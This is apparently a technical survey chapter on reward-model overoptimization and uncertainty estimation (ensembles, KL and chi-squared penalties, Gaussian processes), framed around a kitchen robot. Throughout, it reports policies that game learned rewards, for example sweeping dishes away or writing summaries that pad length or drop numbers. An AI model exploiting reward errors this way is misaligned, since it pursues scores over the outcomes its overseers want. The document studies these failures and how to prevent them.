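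A second predictor fitted to separate labels would underestimate the cost in the same way, so it would also give the new policy a high score. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates the assignment of refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method, which uses one fitted model both to choose assignments and to estimate their benefit, still reported employment gains of around 60 percent. The paper also constructs examples in which the predicted gain is arbitrarily large even though the model is accurate on held-out data, past decisions were random, and separate data were used to choose and evaluate the policy. Of the 55 papers it surveyed in one management journal, 53 had evaluated their policies with a fitted model. The kitchen engineers should therefore not report a policy's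 predicted score as its performance.

A predictor's held-out accuracy is still some guide to how good the resulting policy will be. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that more accurate language reward models tended to produce better policies, though the link weakened when the test questions differed from those the policy later faced.

### When a KL penalty is not enough

The usual protection is to maximize the predicted reward minus α times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The penalty is meant to keep a language model from drifting far enough to exploit weaknesses in its reward model (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Whether it works depends partly on how often the predictor makes extreme errors.

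Kwa and colleagues write the predicted reward as the true reward V plus an error X. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. If the starting policy's predicted rewards are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average predicted reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. The proof for language models assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text. If V is light-tailed, the average true reward of such policies ends up no higher than the starting policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

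Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x², and a new policy makes errors above some size t occur in a fraction 1/t of episodes. This adds about 1 or more to the average predicted reward. The table compares the KL divergence this requires with the divergence required when errors are normally distributed.

| Error size t | Share of episodes in the new policy | KL divergence, heavy-tailed errors | KL divergence, normal errors |
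|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 percent | 0.14 | 5 |
| 100 | 1 percent | 0.036 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 percent | 0.006 | 500 |

When the predictor's errors are heavy-tailed, the policy does best by exploiting huge errors very rarely, which barely increases the penalty. The penalty for this strategy grows with the size of the error if the errors are normally distributed.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the best policy's true reward grows without limit as α goes to zero if the true reward V and the error X are independent and both light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and the predicted reward has a continuous distribution. Independence is the doubtful condition, because in the kitchen example, sweeping the dishes away causes both a low true reward and a large overestimate.

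To test whether the errors are heavy-tailed or light-tailed in practice, the researchers sampled rewards from two open language reward models. Most of the samples looked roughly normal, and one set was ambiguous. They infer that the errors are probably light-tailed too. Even if the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy that exploits them while keeping KL divergence low is only one of many high-scoring policies, and training may not find it.

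Ending the predictor in a sigmoid prevents this failure for whole-episode scores, since no prediction can exceed 1. The failure in the 2 percent example above could still occur, because all the predictions there were already between 0 and 1.

### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of overoptimization, using language models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights as the true reward. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they held out 10 percent of these for testing. They trained smaller predictors, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on the rest and then optimized answers against those predictors.

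The true reward first rose and then fell, while the predicted reward kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward followed

R(d) = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

The coefficients a and b must be fitted for each predictor and method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b, and the other curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). If a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, best-of-n peaks at d = 3. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d = 3 corresponds to choosing among about 22,000 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

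The paper attributes the gap between a and the slope of the predicted reward mainly to selection among noisy estimates. It attributes b, which makes the true reward start to fall, mainly to answers unlike those in the predictor's training data. Larger predictors had a smaller b. Larger policies started out better and so gained less from training, but they did not overoptimize more.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, predictors of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more labels gave a higher true reward and less overoptimization. Quadrupling the number of labels helped substantially, but making four passes over the same labels did not. The 2,000 threshold does not carry over to the kitchen, where each label is a score, the task is narrow and the encoder already extracts much of the information the predictor needs.

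The 2024 study of direct alignment algorithms found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. So a system can overoptimize even when it has no predictor for engineers to inspect.

### Measurements on current models

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how a and b depend on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias studied this question in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026). They used a reward model with 70 billion weights to supply the true reward, and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights as predictors. They trained each predictor on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n reached with each predictor.

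This peak grew roughly as a constant plus a multiple of √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the labels by 500 but raises √(log M) by only 40 percent. The pattern also held when added noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest predictor, a formula with plain log M fits about as well, so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

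Aouad and colleagues derive the rule from a simple model in which every answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. No policy with a KL budget of K can then gain more than

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. When K is the smaller of the two terms, the policy leaves possible gains unused. When K is the larger, further optimization only follows errors. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of labels, so that doubling the labels justifies raising K by about 0.7.

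In the model, a label gives no information about answers outside the comparison, which is too pessimistic for a predictor that generalizes. The experiments also selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy. The drawer experiment of Luo and colleagues is a closer measurement for robots. In it, training nearly doubled the share of episodes with the wrong drawer. Nobody has published such curves for predictors fitted to a few dozen episode scores.

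### What limits exploitation, and what it costs

The simplest limit is to stop training early. This saves computing time, but engineers give up any true reward the policy would still have gained. The predicted reward keeps rising after the true reward peaks, so engineers need fresh true scores from policies saved at several points to find the peak. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a related theoretical case. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed, flawed objective tends to cause catastrophe, but limiting its capabilities by the right amount avoids this and still gives valuable results.

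In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked like early stopping. At a given KL divergence, runs with a penalty reached a higher predicted reward than runs without one, but no higher true reward, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) links smaller KL penalties to more reward hacking.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the usual penalty on actions with a penalty on how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there. The second penalty used the chi-squared divergence, Σ μ_new²/μ_base − 1, where μ is that frequency. It penalizes behavior that is rare under the base policy much more heavily than the KL divergence does. If an action's frequency rises from 10 to 50 percent, the KL divergence is 0.5 and the chi-squared divergence is 1.8. If it rises from 0.1 to 50 percent, the KL divergence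 is 2.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 249.

The table shows the true reward in their five tasks, where higher is better. The chatbot is the only one with a learned reward.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
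| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | Not run |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Either penalty prevented the collapse seen without one. In pandemic control and insulin dosing, however, the policy trained with the KL penalty on actions was only about as good as the base policy it started from. A penalty on divergence can also limit real improvement, because it discourages departures from the base policy whether they exploit the predictor's errors or earn more true reward. In pandemic control, the policy trained on the true reward did far better than the base policy, and none of the penalties tested achieved more than about a fifth of that gain.

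These figures are for the best penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward. To choose a strength, the kitchen engineers would have to train several policies and have the expert score some episodes from each. The chi-squared penalty also requires a second network, trained to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the old one's.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this penalty can guarantee an improvement. If the predicted and true rewards have correlation r under the base policy, the true reward rises whenever the predicted gain, measured in standard deviations, exceeds √((1 − r²)χ²). With r = 0.9, the threshold is 0.6 for the first frequency change above and 6.9 for the second. The guarantee does not cover behavior the base policy never shows, and r is hard to estimate from a few labels.

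*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains the policy to do well under the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the predicted one. In the paper's tests, this gave better worst-case results than the chi-squared penalty. It has the same weakness, because the assumed correlation doesn't limit how low the true reward can be in unvisited states.

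More varied labels reduce the errors themselves, at the price of the expert's time. Labels from the new policy's own episodes are the most useful, since they show where it has drifted and which shortcuts it has found. Adding more predictors fitted to the old labels does not help with an error they all share. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of collecting fresh labels in k rounds, refitting the predictor each time, as an extra true reward of

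b · d · log k

This assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances d add up. The second round then adds 0.69·b·d, and the fifth adds only 0.22·b·d. The rounds don't change a, so the engineers should still expect the winner among many policies to do worse than its estimate.

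## Ensembles as a measure of what the predictor does not know

The kitchen predictor outputs one number per episode, so a wild guess looks the same as a well-supported estimate. To tell them apart, the engineers can train an ensemble, which is a group of predictors fitted to the same 40 labels. The predictors should agree on an episode's score if the labels are enough to determine it, and may differ if they are not. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models with uncertainty estimates, describes ensembles as the predominant method for language reward models.

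### Fitting the members

The procedure has three steps.

1. Fit K predictors R̂₁, …, R̂_K, with some random difference in how each one is trained.
2. Run all of them on every episode τ and take the mean as the estimated reward: R̄(τ) = (1/K) Σₖ R̂ₖ(τ)
3. Take the standard deviation as the epistemic uncertainty: u(τ) = √[Σₖ (R̂ₖ(τ) − R̄(τ))² / (K − 1)]

If five members score an episode 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the estimate is 0.6 and the uncertainty is 0.16.

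Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) introduced the usual method, the deep ensemble, in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They recommend five neural networks by default. Each trains on all the data, but with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. Each network also predicts the variance of the noise in each label. The average of these variances estimates the aleatoric uncertainty, the variance between the networks' predicted scores estimates the epistemic uncertainty, and the sum estimates the total. A noise variance is hard to learn from 40 scores, so the kitchen engineers would do better to estimate it by having the expert score some episodes twice.

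Different starting weights won't make the members of an ensemble differ if each is a ridge head on a frozen encoder, because ridge regression has a single best solution and every member would reach it. The engineers can instead train each member on a bootstrap sample, which is 40 episodes drawn at random from the original 40, with repeats allowed. A sample contains about 25 different episodes on average. If only one labeled episode includes a wine glass, 36 percent of the samples leave it out, so the members' predictions will differ on wine glasses. The engineers should resample whole episodes, not single frames, just as they should when splitting the data.

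When neural networks are trained on bootstrap samples, the missing data can hurt more than the added variety helps. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues got worse results with them than with the full data. Jain and Bates (2025) explain in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* that disagreement in a deep ensemble measures how much the result depends on randomness in training, but not how much it depends on which examples happened to have labels. In their tests on classifiers, randomness in training was the larger source of uncertainty, which explains why deep ensembles work well without resampling. With a ridge head, randomness in training contributes no uncertainty.

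*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) describes another source of variety, random prior functions. Each member is the sum of a fixed random function pₖ and a trainable function fₖ. The scores are resampled or given a little random noise, and training adjusts fₖ until pₖ + fₖ matches them. Near the labeled episodes, fₖ cancels the differences between the random functions. Elsewhere, the scores don't constrain fₖ to do this, so the members disagree.

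### Where disagreement grows and where it does not

Many functions fit the same 40 scores but differ elsewhere, so the ensemble's members should disagree more as episodes become less like the labeled ones. This happens only if the members extrapolate differently.

Suppose one of the encoder's features is zero in all 40 labeled episodes and 1 when the robot wipes the table with a wet cloth. The ridge penalty sets this feature's weight to zero in every member, whichever episodes its bootstrap sample contains. The feature therefore adds no disagreement among the members, even though the labels give no information about how to score wiping with a wet cloth. Osband and colleagues describe the same failure in an agent that has only received zero rewards, where a bootstrap ensemble may predict zero everywhere.

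Random prior functions fix this case. For a linear model with normally distributed noise, Osband and colleagues prove that their procedure gives exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of weights that remain plausible given the data. If the expert's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and λ is 1, the members' weights have a standard deviation of 0.1 for the wet-cloth feature and 0.01 for a feature whose squared values sum to 99 over the labeled episodes.

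A sigmoid output can also hide disagreement between ensemble members. If the values going into the sigmoid range from 4 to 8 across the members, the predicted scores range only from 0.982 to 0.9997. Training for high predicted reward pushes the policy towards episodes like this, with scores close to 1. Engineers can also compute the standard deviation of the values before the sigmoid, which still shows the disagreement.

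*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) suggests another reason very large networks may disagree too little, which is that each network may act internally as an ensemble. The paper shows that if each member of an ensemble is itself the average of many models, the random differences cancel within each member and the members become nearly identical. With random forests, which average many decision trees, disagreement between forests shrank as the number of trees in each one grew.

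### The effect of shared errors

Members can share errors because they have the same labels, the same features or the same form. The standard formulas for correlated averages, which Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, apply to reward models, show how much this matters. Suppose each member's error has an average of zero and a variance of s², and any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The error of the mean then has variance

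s² [1/K + ρ(K − 1)/K]

and the expected squared disagreement, u², is

s² (1 − ρ)

With five members and a correlation of 0.8, the first formula gives 0.2 + 0.64 = 0.84. Averaging therefore leaves 84 percent of the variance, and the disagreement reveals only 20 percent of it. (Afrin and Shihab divide by K rather than K − 1 when they compute disagreement, which would give 16 percent.)

| Correlation between members' errors | Variance left after averaging 5 | Variance left after averaging 20 | Variance visible as disagreement |
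|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 52% | 43% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 84% | 81% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 96% | 95% | 5% |

If five kitchen predictors each have a typical error of 0.15 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, their average has a typical error of 0.14. They disagree by only 0.07, which makes the ensemble look about twice as accurate as it is. With independent errors, disagreement overstates the error, because the predictors disagree by 0.15 while their average is off by about 0.07. For five predictors, disagreement matches the typical error of the average only when the correlation is about 0.44.

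Shared errors also limit how well an ensemble protects against picking a policy that scores well by chance. For the top-scoring of 100 equally good policies, averaging five independent predictors reduces the overestimate from 0.38 to 0.17, but averaging five whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 reduces it only to 0.34.

A shared error can't be detected from the members' outputs alone. Suppose all five predictors overrate sweeping the dishes onto the floor by 0.5. Their outputs would be the same if they were right and the expert's score were 0.5 too low. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general, so estimating ρ requires true scores. The engineers can subtract the expert's score from each member's prediction on held-out episodes and correlate the differences.

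Noise in the expert's scores makes this estimate too high, because the same noise enters every member's measured error. If the members' errors have a standard deviation of 0.15 and a true correlation of 0.5, and the expert's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the measured correlation is 0.65. Afrin and Shihab remove this inflation with a second, independent score for each episode. The engineers would measure one member's error against the first score and the other's against the second, so that the noise averages out of the product of the two errors. This would not remove a lasting bias in the expert's judgment.

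### Members fine-tuned from one pretrained network

Predictors fine-tuned from the same pretrained network are likely to make correlated errors, since they start from the same features. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) ran an early test of whether an ensemble of such predictors is still useful. They copied a pretrained language model with 417 million weights, gave each copy a new random output layer and a resampled set of human comparisons between summaries, and fine-tuned all its weights.

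The ensemble was first used to choose which comparisons to label. The program repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and picked the one on which its members disagreed most, until it had 4,096 labels. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Two other selection rules did no better.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels drawn from a reward model trained on the full dataset. This gave them the exact probability behind every label, so they could separate the ensemble's errors from noise in the labels. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. Resampling the data raised it slightly, but the difference could have been due to chance. They suspected that the members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model, and suggested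 pretraining several models instead.

Ensemble-guided labeling had worked better for networks trained from scratch. As Gleave and Irving note, it saved labels in about three quarters of the robot and video-game tasks of Christiano and colleagues, and it later helped in Shin and colleagues' maze. The summarization test covers only one task, and random choice may be unusually hard to beat there.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested the suspected cause directly. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model with five more seeds. This gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering users helpfully, and writing factually accurate news summaries.

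On data like the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For Reddit summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one only 57 percent of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40 percent if they did not. Random picks would match 6 percent of the time.

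Models from the same pretraining run share some of their errors. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its pick 2.21 points above its average for a single summary. The gain was 89 percent as large when other models from the same pretraining run scored the picks, and 76 percent as large when models from other runs did. An ensemble with one pretraining run would therefore miss part of the overestimate that an ensemble with several would detect.

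Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models came from different pretraining runs. The next table compares an average single reward model with ensembles of five that use the mean prediction. A larger reward model, trained on the same comparisons, scored the results.

| Reward model | Best of 64 Reddit summaries, largest models: share better than the untrained policy's | Reinforcement learning for helpfulness, smallest models, weak KL penalty: average reward |
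|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | −0.35 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, one pretraining run | 87.3% | 0.04 |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 1.22 |

The second column shows a case where a single model failed badly and different pretraining helped most, but most differences were smaller. A second judge, a language model not trained on the comparisons, also rated ensembles above single models, but its ratings showed more overoptimization. Taking the minimum or subtracting the standard deviation gave results close to those of the plain mean.

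Even ensemble members with different pretraining shared errors. In the helpfulness task, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8 percent in the comparison data to about 50 percent after training on the ensemble's mean score. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. News summaries trained for accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Policies trained on single members drifted in the same directions.

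Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to give useful uncertainty estimates near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate uncertainty far from the training data. Training the policy moves it away from that boundary, into regions where all the ensemble members may extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

### Tests on newer models

The reward models in those two studies are now old and small. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) again builds five predictors from a single pretrained model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, but trains each on a separate set of about 10,000 comparisons. A larger language model supplied the labels. On 37,614 held-out comparisons, the mean prediction picked the right answer 92.0 percent of the time in the tenth where the predictors disagreed least and 59.4 percent in the tenth where they disagreed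 most.

So disagreement does carry information about error, but the members share most of their mistakes. Individually they were right 74 to 75 percent of the time, and their mean was right 75.7 percent. A majority vote of five predictors with 75 percent accuracy and independent errors would be right 90 percent of the time. Some of the shared errors may come from noise in the labels.

The closeness of the mean prediction to one half, a simpler signal, also separated errors from correct predictions better than disagreement did. Disagreement was higher for a randomly chosen error than for a randomly chosen correct prediction 67 percent of the time, while the mean prediction was closer to one half for the error 71 percent of the time. This signal makes sense for comparisons, where a probability of one half means the predictor gives both answers an equal chance of being better. It does not work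 for kitchen scores, because a predicted score of 0.5 may be a confident prediction that half the table is clear.

Formenti and colleagues then trained language models to write pairs of answers on which the predictors disagree. This raised the share of pairs with both high disagreement and a wrong mean prediction from 4.4 to 9.6 percent. But disagreement was still below the threshold on about half of the new pairs that the ensemble got wrong, so labeling only high-disagreement pairs would have missed them.

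Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured error correlations between language models used as judges, including recent ones. These judges follow a prompt and have mostly not been fitted to scores, but they show whether different models make different mistakes. The study converts each correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

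Five members with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones. Ten judges built from five open models had an average correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91 to 93 percent on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Although they come from different companies, the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

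These correlations are between right-or-wrong outcomes, so they look lower than correlations between scores. If each judge is wrong whenever a normally distributed hidden error passes some threshold, hidden errors that correlate at 0.8 produce outcomes that correlate at 0.59 at most. A correlation of 0.8 between reward predictors is therefore not far-fetched.

Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same Qwen model with different seeds. The judges' errors had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. This agrees with the earlier finding that changing the seed adds little variety. But judges from the same model family shared more errors than judges from different families on one dataset and slightly fewer on another. Using different pretrained networks is still sensible, but engineers have to measure whether it helps.

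Correlated members can still improve the estimate. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 math problems. Choosing by the mean of the five scores gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than choosing by a single model's score did on average, and the mean overstated the quality of the chosen answers less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the mean.

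### How many members, and cheaper ways to get them

Five members are usually enough for accuracy alone. With a correlation of 0.8 between members, going from five to 20 lowers the remaining variance only from 84 to 81 percent of a single member's. But the members' disagreement is a noisy estimate when their number, K, is small. For normally distributed predictions, its relative error is about 1/√(2(K − 1)), or 35 percent with five members and 16 percent with 20. This may partly explain why Gleave and Irving's correlation rose with the number of members. Five members is reasonable if each is a fully fine-tuned network, and 20 or more if each is a small head.

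Several heads on one frozen encoder take little more memory or computing time than a single head. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses an ensemble of ten reward models that share one language model with about 2 billion weights. Ten separate copies would take about 90 gigabytes, compared with about 9 for the shared version. The heads still disagreed on test answers, though this disagreement can't reflect anything the shared features leave out.

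Low-rank adapters let each member change the shared network slightly, so the members can differ in their features as well. But they may all end up nearly the same. *POETS* (2026), which builds ensembles of policies rather than reward predictors, found that whether this happens depends on the learning rate. In its best runs on an 8-billion-weight model, where the adapters had a separate learning rate from the shared network, they diverged almost completely within the first 5 percent of training and then slowly converged. With only 40 labels, differences between adapters may also reflect overfitting.

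Dropout gets varied predictions from a single network by switching off a random selection of its units at each pass. The standard deviation over many passes serves as the uncertainty. Osband and colleagues prove that this spread stays the same if the training data contain every example ten times instead of once. This is a serious flaw, because epistemic uncertainty should shrink as evidence accumulates, whereas the size of the spread depends on the chosen dropout rate. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also found that their ensembles matched or beat dropout. Dropout is a fallback for when engineers have one trained network and lack the resources to train another.

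For the kitchen robot, the best use of compute is probably an ensemble of ridge heads on several different frozen encoders. Each encoder has to process the 2,000 recordings only once, and fitting a head then takes almost no time. Four encoders with five heads each give 20 members. Each head should have its own bootstrap sample and random prior function. Formenti and colleagues gave each member a separate training set, but the engineers should not, because 40 labels divided among 20 members would leave only two each.

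The engineers can then compare the disagreement within each encoder's group of five with the disagreement between the group averages. If the group averages differ far more than the members within each group do, an ensemble built on a single encoder would have missed much of the uncertainty.

### Testing disagreement against held-out scores

Before using the disagreement, the engineers should check that it is larger where the errors are larger. The basic test is to compute the error |y − R̄| and the disagreement u for each of a set of episodes that no member trained on, then find the rank correlation between the two.

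The 20 calibration episodes are too few to tell whether the ensemble's disagreement correlates with its error. Even if the two were unrelated, the measured correlation would have a standard deviation of about 0.23, so a value of 0.36 would be weak evidence of a relationship. Detecting a true correlation of 0.36 with 80 percent probability takes about 60 episodes. The engineers can reach that number by cross-validating the whole ensemble, which adds errors and disagreements for the 40 fitting episodes.

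Even a perfect uncertainty estimate gives a correlation well below 1, because an uncertain prediction can be right by luck. Suppose u exactly matches the typical size of the error for each episode, and that size is within a factor of 1.65 of the median for about two thirds of episodes. The correlation would still be only about 0.4. A low correlation may therefore mean that all the episodes are about equally hard to score. Sorting the episodes by disagreement and comparing the average error in the top and bottom thirds is more informative.

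The engineers should run the same test on simpler signals, such as the distance from an episode's features to those of the nearest labeled episode. If that distance predicts large errors equally well, the ensemble is not needed to warn of them, though its mean may still be the better estimate of reward.

The engineers also check whether the disagreement u is the right size. They average the squared errors, subtract the variance of the expert's noise, and divide by the average of u². The result should be near 1. With five members and a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, it would be 0.84/0.2 = 4.2, and multiplying every u by √4.2, or about 2, would correct u on average. This doesn't help with an episode on which all the members make the same mistake, because u is zero there.

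Some of the test episodes should come from the trained policy, because the reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues looked interchangeable until a policy had optimized against them. The most useful episodes to score are those with a high predicted reward and little disagreement among the ensemble members. If the expert gives several of these low scores, the members share an error, and the engineers need new labels or different features before they train further.

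## Gaussian processes and Bayesian output layers

Gaussian processes and Bayesian output layers start from a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible reward functions, and use the expert's scores to narrow it to a posterior. A formula then gives both the reward estimate and its uncertainty, so these methods need only one fit, whereas an ensemble needs several fitted predictors to show where the labels leave the reward uncertain.

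### A distribution over reward functions

A Gaussian process is a normal distribution over functions, where each function is a possible rule for turning an episode's features into a score. Fitting one is like drawing thousands of smooth random curves and keeping those that pass close to the expert's scores. For a new episode, the average height of the remaining curves is the predicted reward, and their spread is the epistemic uncertainty. Both have exact formulas, so there is no need to draw the curves.

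The engineers first choose a prior mean m, the score they expect without any information, and a kernel k(x, x′), which sets how closely the rewards of episodes with features x and x′ are related. The usual choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

Here s² is the prior variance, and the length scale ℓ sets how far apart two episodes can be and still have similar rewards. With ℓ = 1, the correlation between two episodes' rewards is 0.61 if the episodes are one unit apart and 0.01 if they are three units apart.

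Let y be the scores of n labeled episodes, K the n × n matrix of kernel values between them, k(x) the list of kernel values between a new episode and each labeled one, and σ² the variance of the expert's noise. The reward of the new episode then has a normal posterior with mean μ and variance v:

μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Suppose each episode has one feature x, and an expert scored one episode 0.2 at x = 0 and another 0.8 at x = 1. The prior mean is 0.5 and the prior variance is 0.09, so 90 percent of prior values lie between 0 and 1. The length scale is 1 and the noise variance is 0.01. The matrix K + σ²I then has 0.10 on its diagonal and 0.055 elsewhere. Multiplying its inverse by the scores' deviations from the prior mean, −0.3 and 0.3, gives weights of −6.6 and 6.6. At x = 3 the kernel values are 0.001 and 0.012, so the posterior mean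 is 0.5 − 6.6 × 0.001 + 6.6 × 0.012 = 0.57.

| Feature x | Posterior mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (scored 0.2) | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 1 (scored 0.8) | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.30 |

At the two scored points, the mean lies between the score and 0.5, because the scores are noisy. At x = 3 the prediction is almost back to the prior, while a straight line through the two scores would reach 2.0, twice the highest possible score. The standard deviations measure uncertainty about the expert's average score for such an episode. A single new score would also include the expert's noise, which raises its standard deviation at x = 0.5 from 0.09 to 0.14.

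The formula for the variance doesn't include the scores y, so before the expert labels an episode, the engineers can calculate how much the label would reduce the uncertainty. But if two nearly identical episodes get very different scores, the uncertainty is as small as if the scores had agreed, unless the engineers refit the kernel or the noise variance.

### Why small label sets suit the method

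The slow step in fitting a Gaussian process is inverting an n × n matrix, where n is the number of labels. This takes on the order of n³ operations. With 60 labels that is about 216,000 operations, which take a fraction of a millisecond. With 100,000 labels it is about 10¹⁵ operations, and the matrix alone fills 80 gigabytes.

Repeated updates slow the method down much earlier. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) used a Gaussian process to search for the minimum of a test function through pairwise comparisons. With two inputs, it completed about 850 comparisons in ten hours. With ten inputs, it ran out of memory after 650. A matrix for the 1,300 points in those 650 comparisons takes only about 14 megabytes, so other parts of the software probably used most of the memory.

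A more important advantage with 40 kitchen scores is that the engineers only need to fit s and ℓ after estimating σ from the expert's repeated scores.

### What breaks it

A few well-chosen features work much better as input than raw images, because the kernel depends on distances. If each episode is described by 1,000 independent, normally distributed features with a standard deviation of 1, almost all pairs of episodes are between 43 and 47 units apart. With a length scale of 1, no labeled episode is close enough to affect a prediction, so every new episode gets the prior mean. With a length scale of 45, every new episode is about equally similar to all the labeled ones, so the predictions are nearly the same. Real images are less random than this, but a change in daylight alters far more pixels than a crack in a glass does.

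With the wrong kernel, a predictor can report low uncertainty even when its prediction is far off. The squared-exponential kernel assumes that rewards change smoothly, but a kitchen score drops abruptly when a plate breaks. Suppose the true reward in the example above jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 somewhere between x = 0 and x = 1. The true reward at x = 0.5 is then either 0.2 or 0.8, so the prediction of 0.50 is off by 0.3, more than three times its standard deviation.

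The length scale is also hard to fit with few labels. The usual method picks the value that makes the observed scores most probable. For scores of 0.2 and 0.8, with the other settings fixed, that value is practically zero, so every new episode gets a prediction of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.30. If both scores were 0.8, the best-fitting length scale would be infinite, and every episode would get a prediction of 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.07, however different it was from the two labeled ones. The fit is much more reliable with forty scores than with two, but fitting a separate length scale for each of ten features could bring the problem back. The engineers can use one length scale for all features and average the predictions over several plausible values.

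### A few ratings for a robot hand

*Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014) used this method on a real robot. A five-fingered hand had to pick up a cardboard box filled with metal bars, without a camera or any information about the object. The Gaussian process predicted an expert's rating, from −1,000 to 1,000, from the forces at the fingertips. The policy learned from the predicted mean, and the standard deviation helped determine when to ask the expert for a rating.

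After each round of 15 grasps, the program picked the grasp that looked most likely to beat the best one so far. It requested a rating for that grasp only if the expert had not yet rated it and the standard deviation of the prediction was more than three times that of the rating noise. In simulation, raising this threshold from 1.3 to 1.5 had roughly halved the number of ratings, with a moderate effect on performance.

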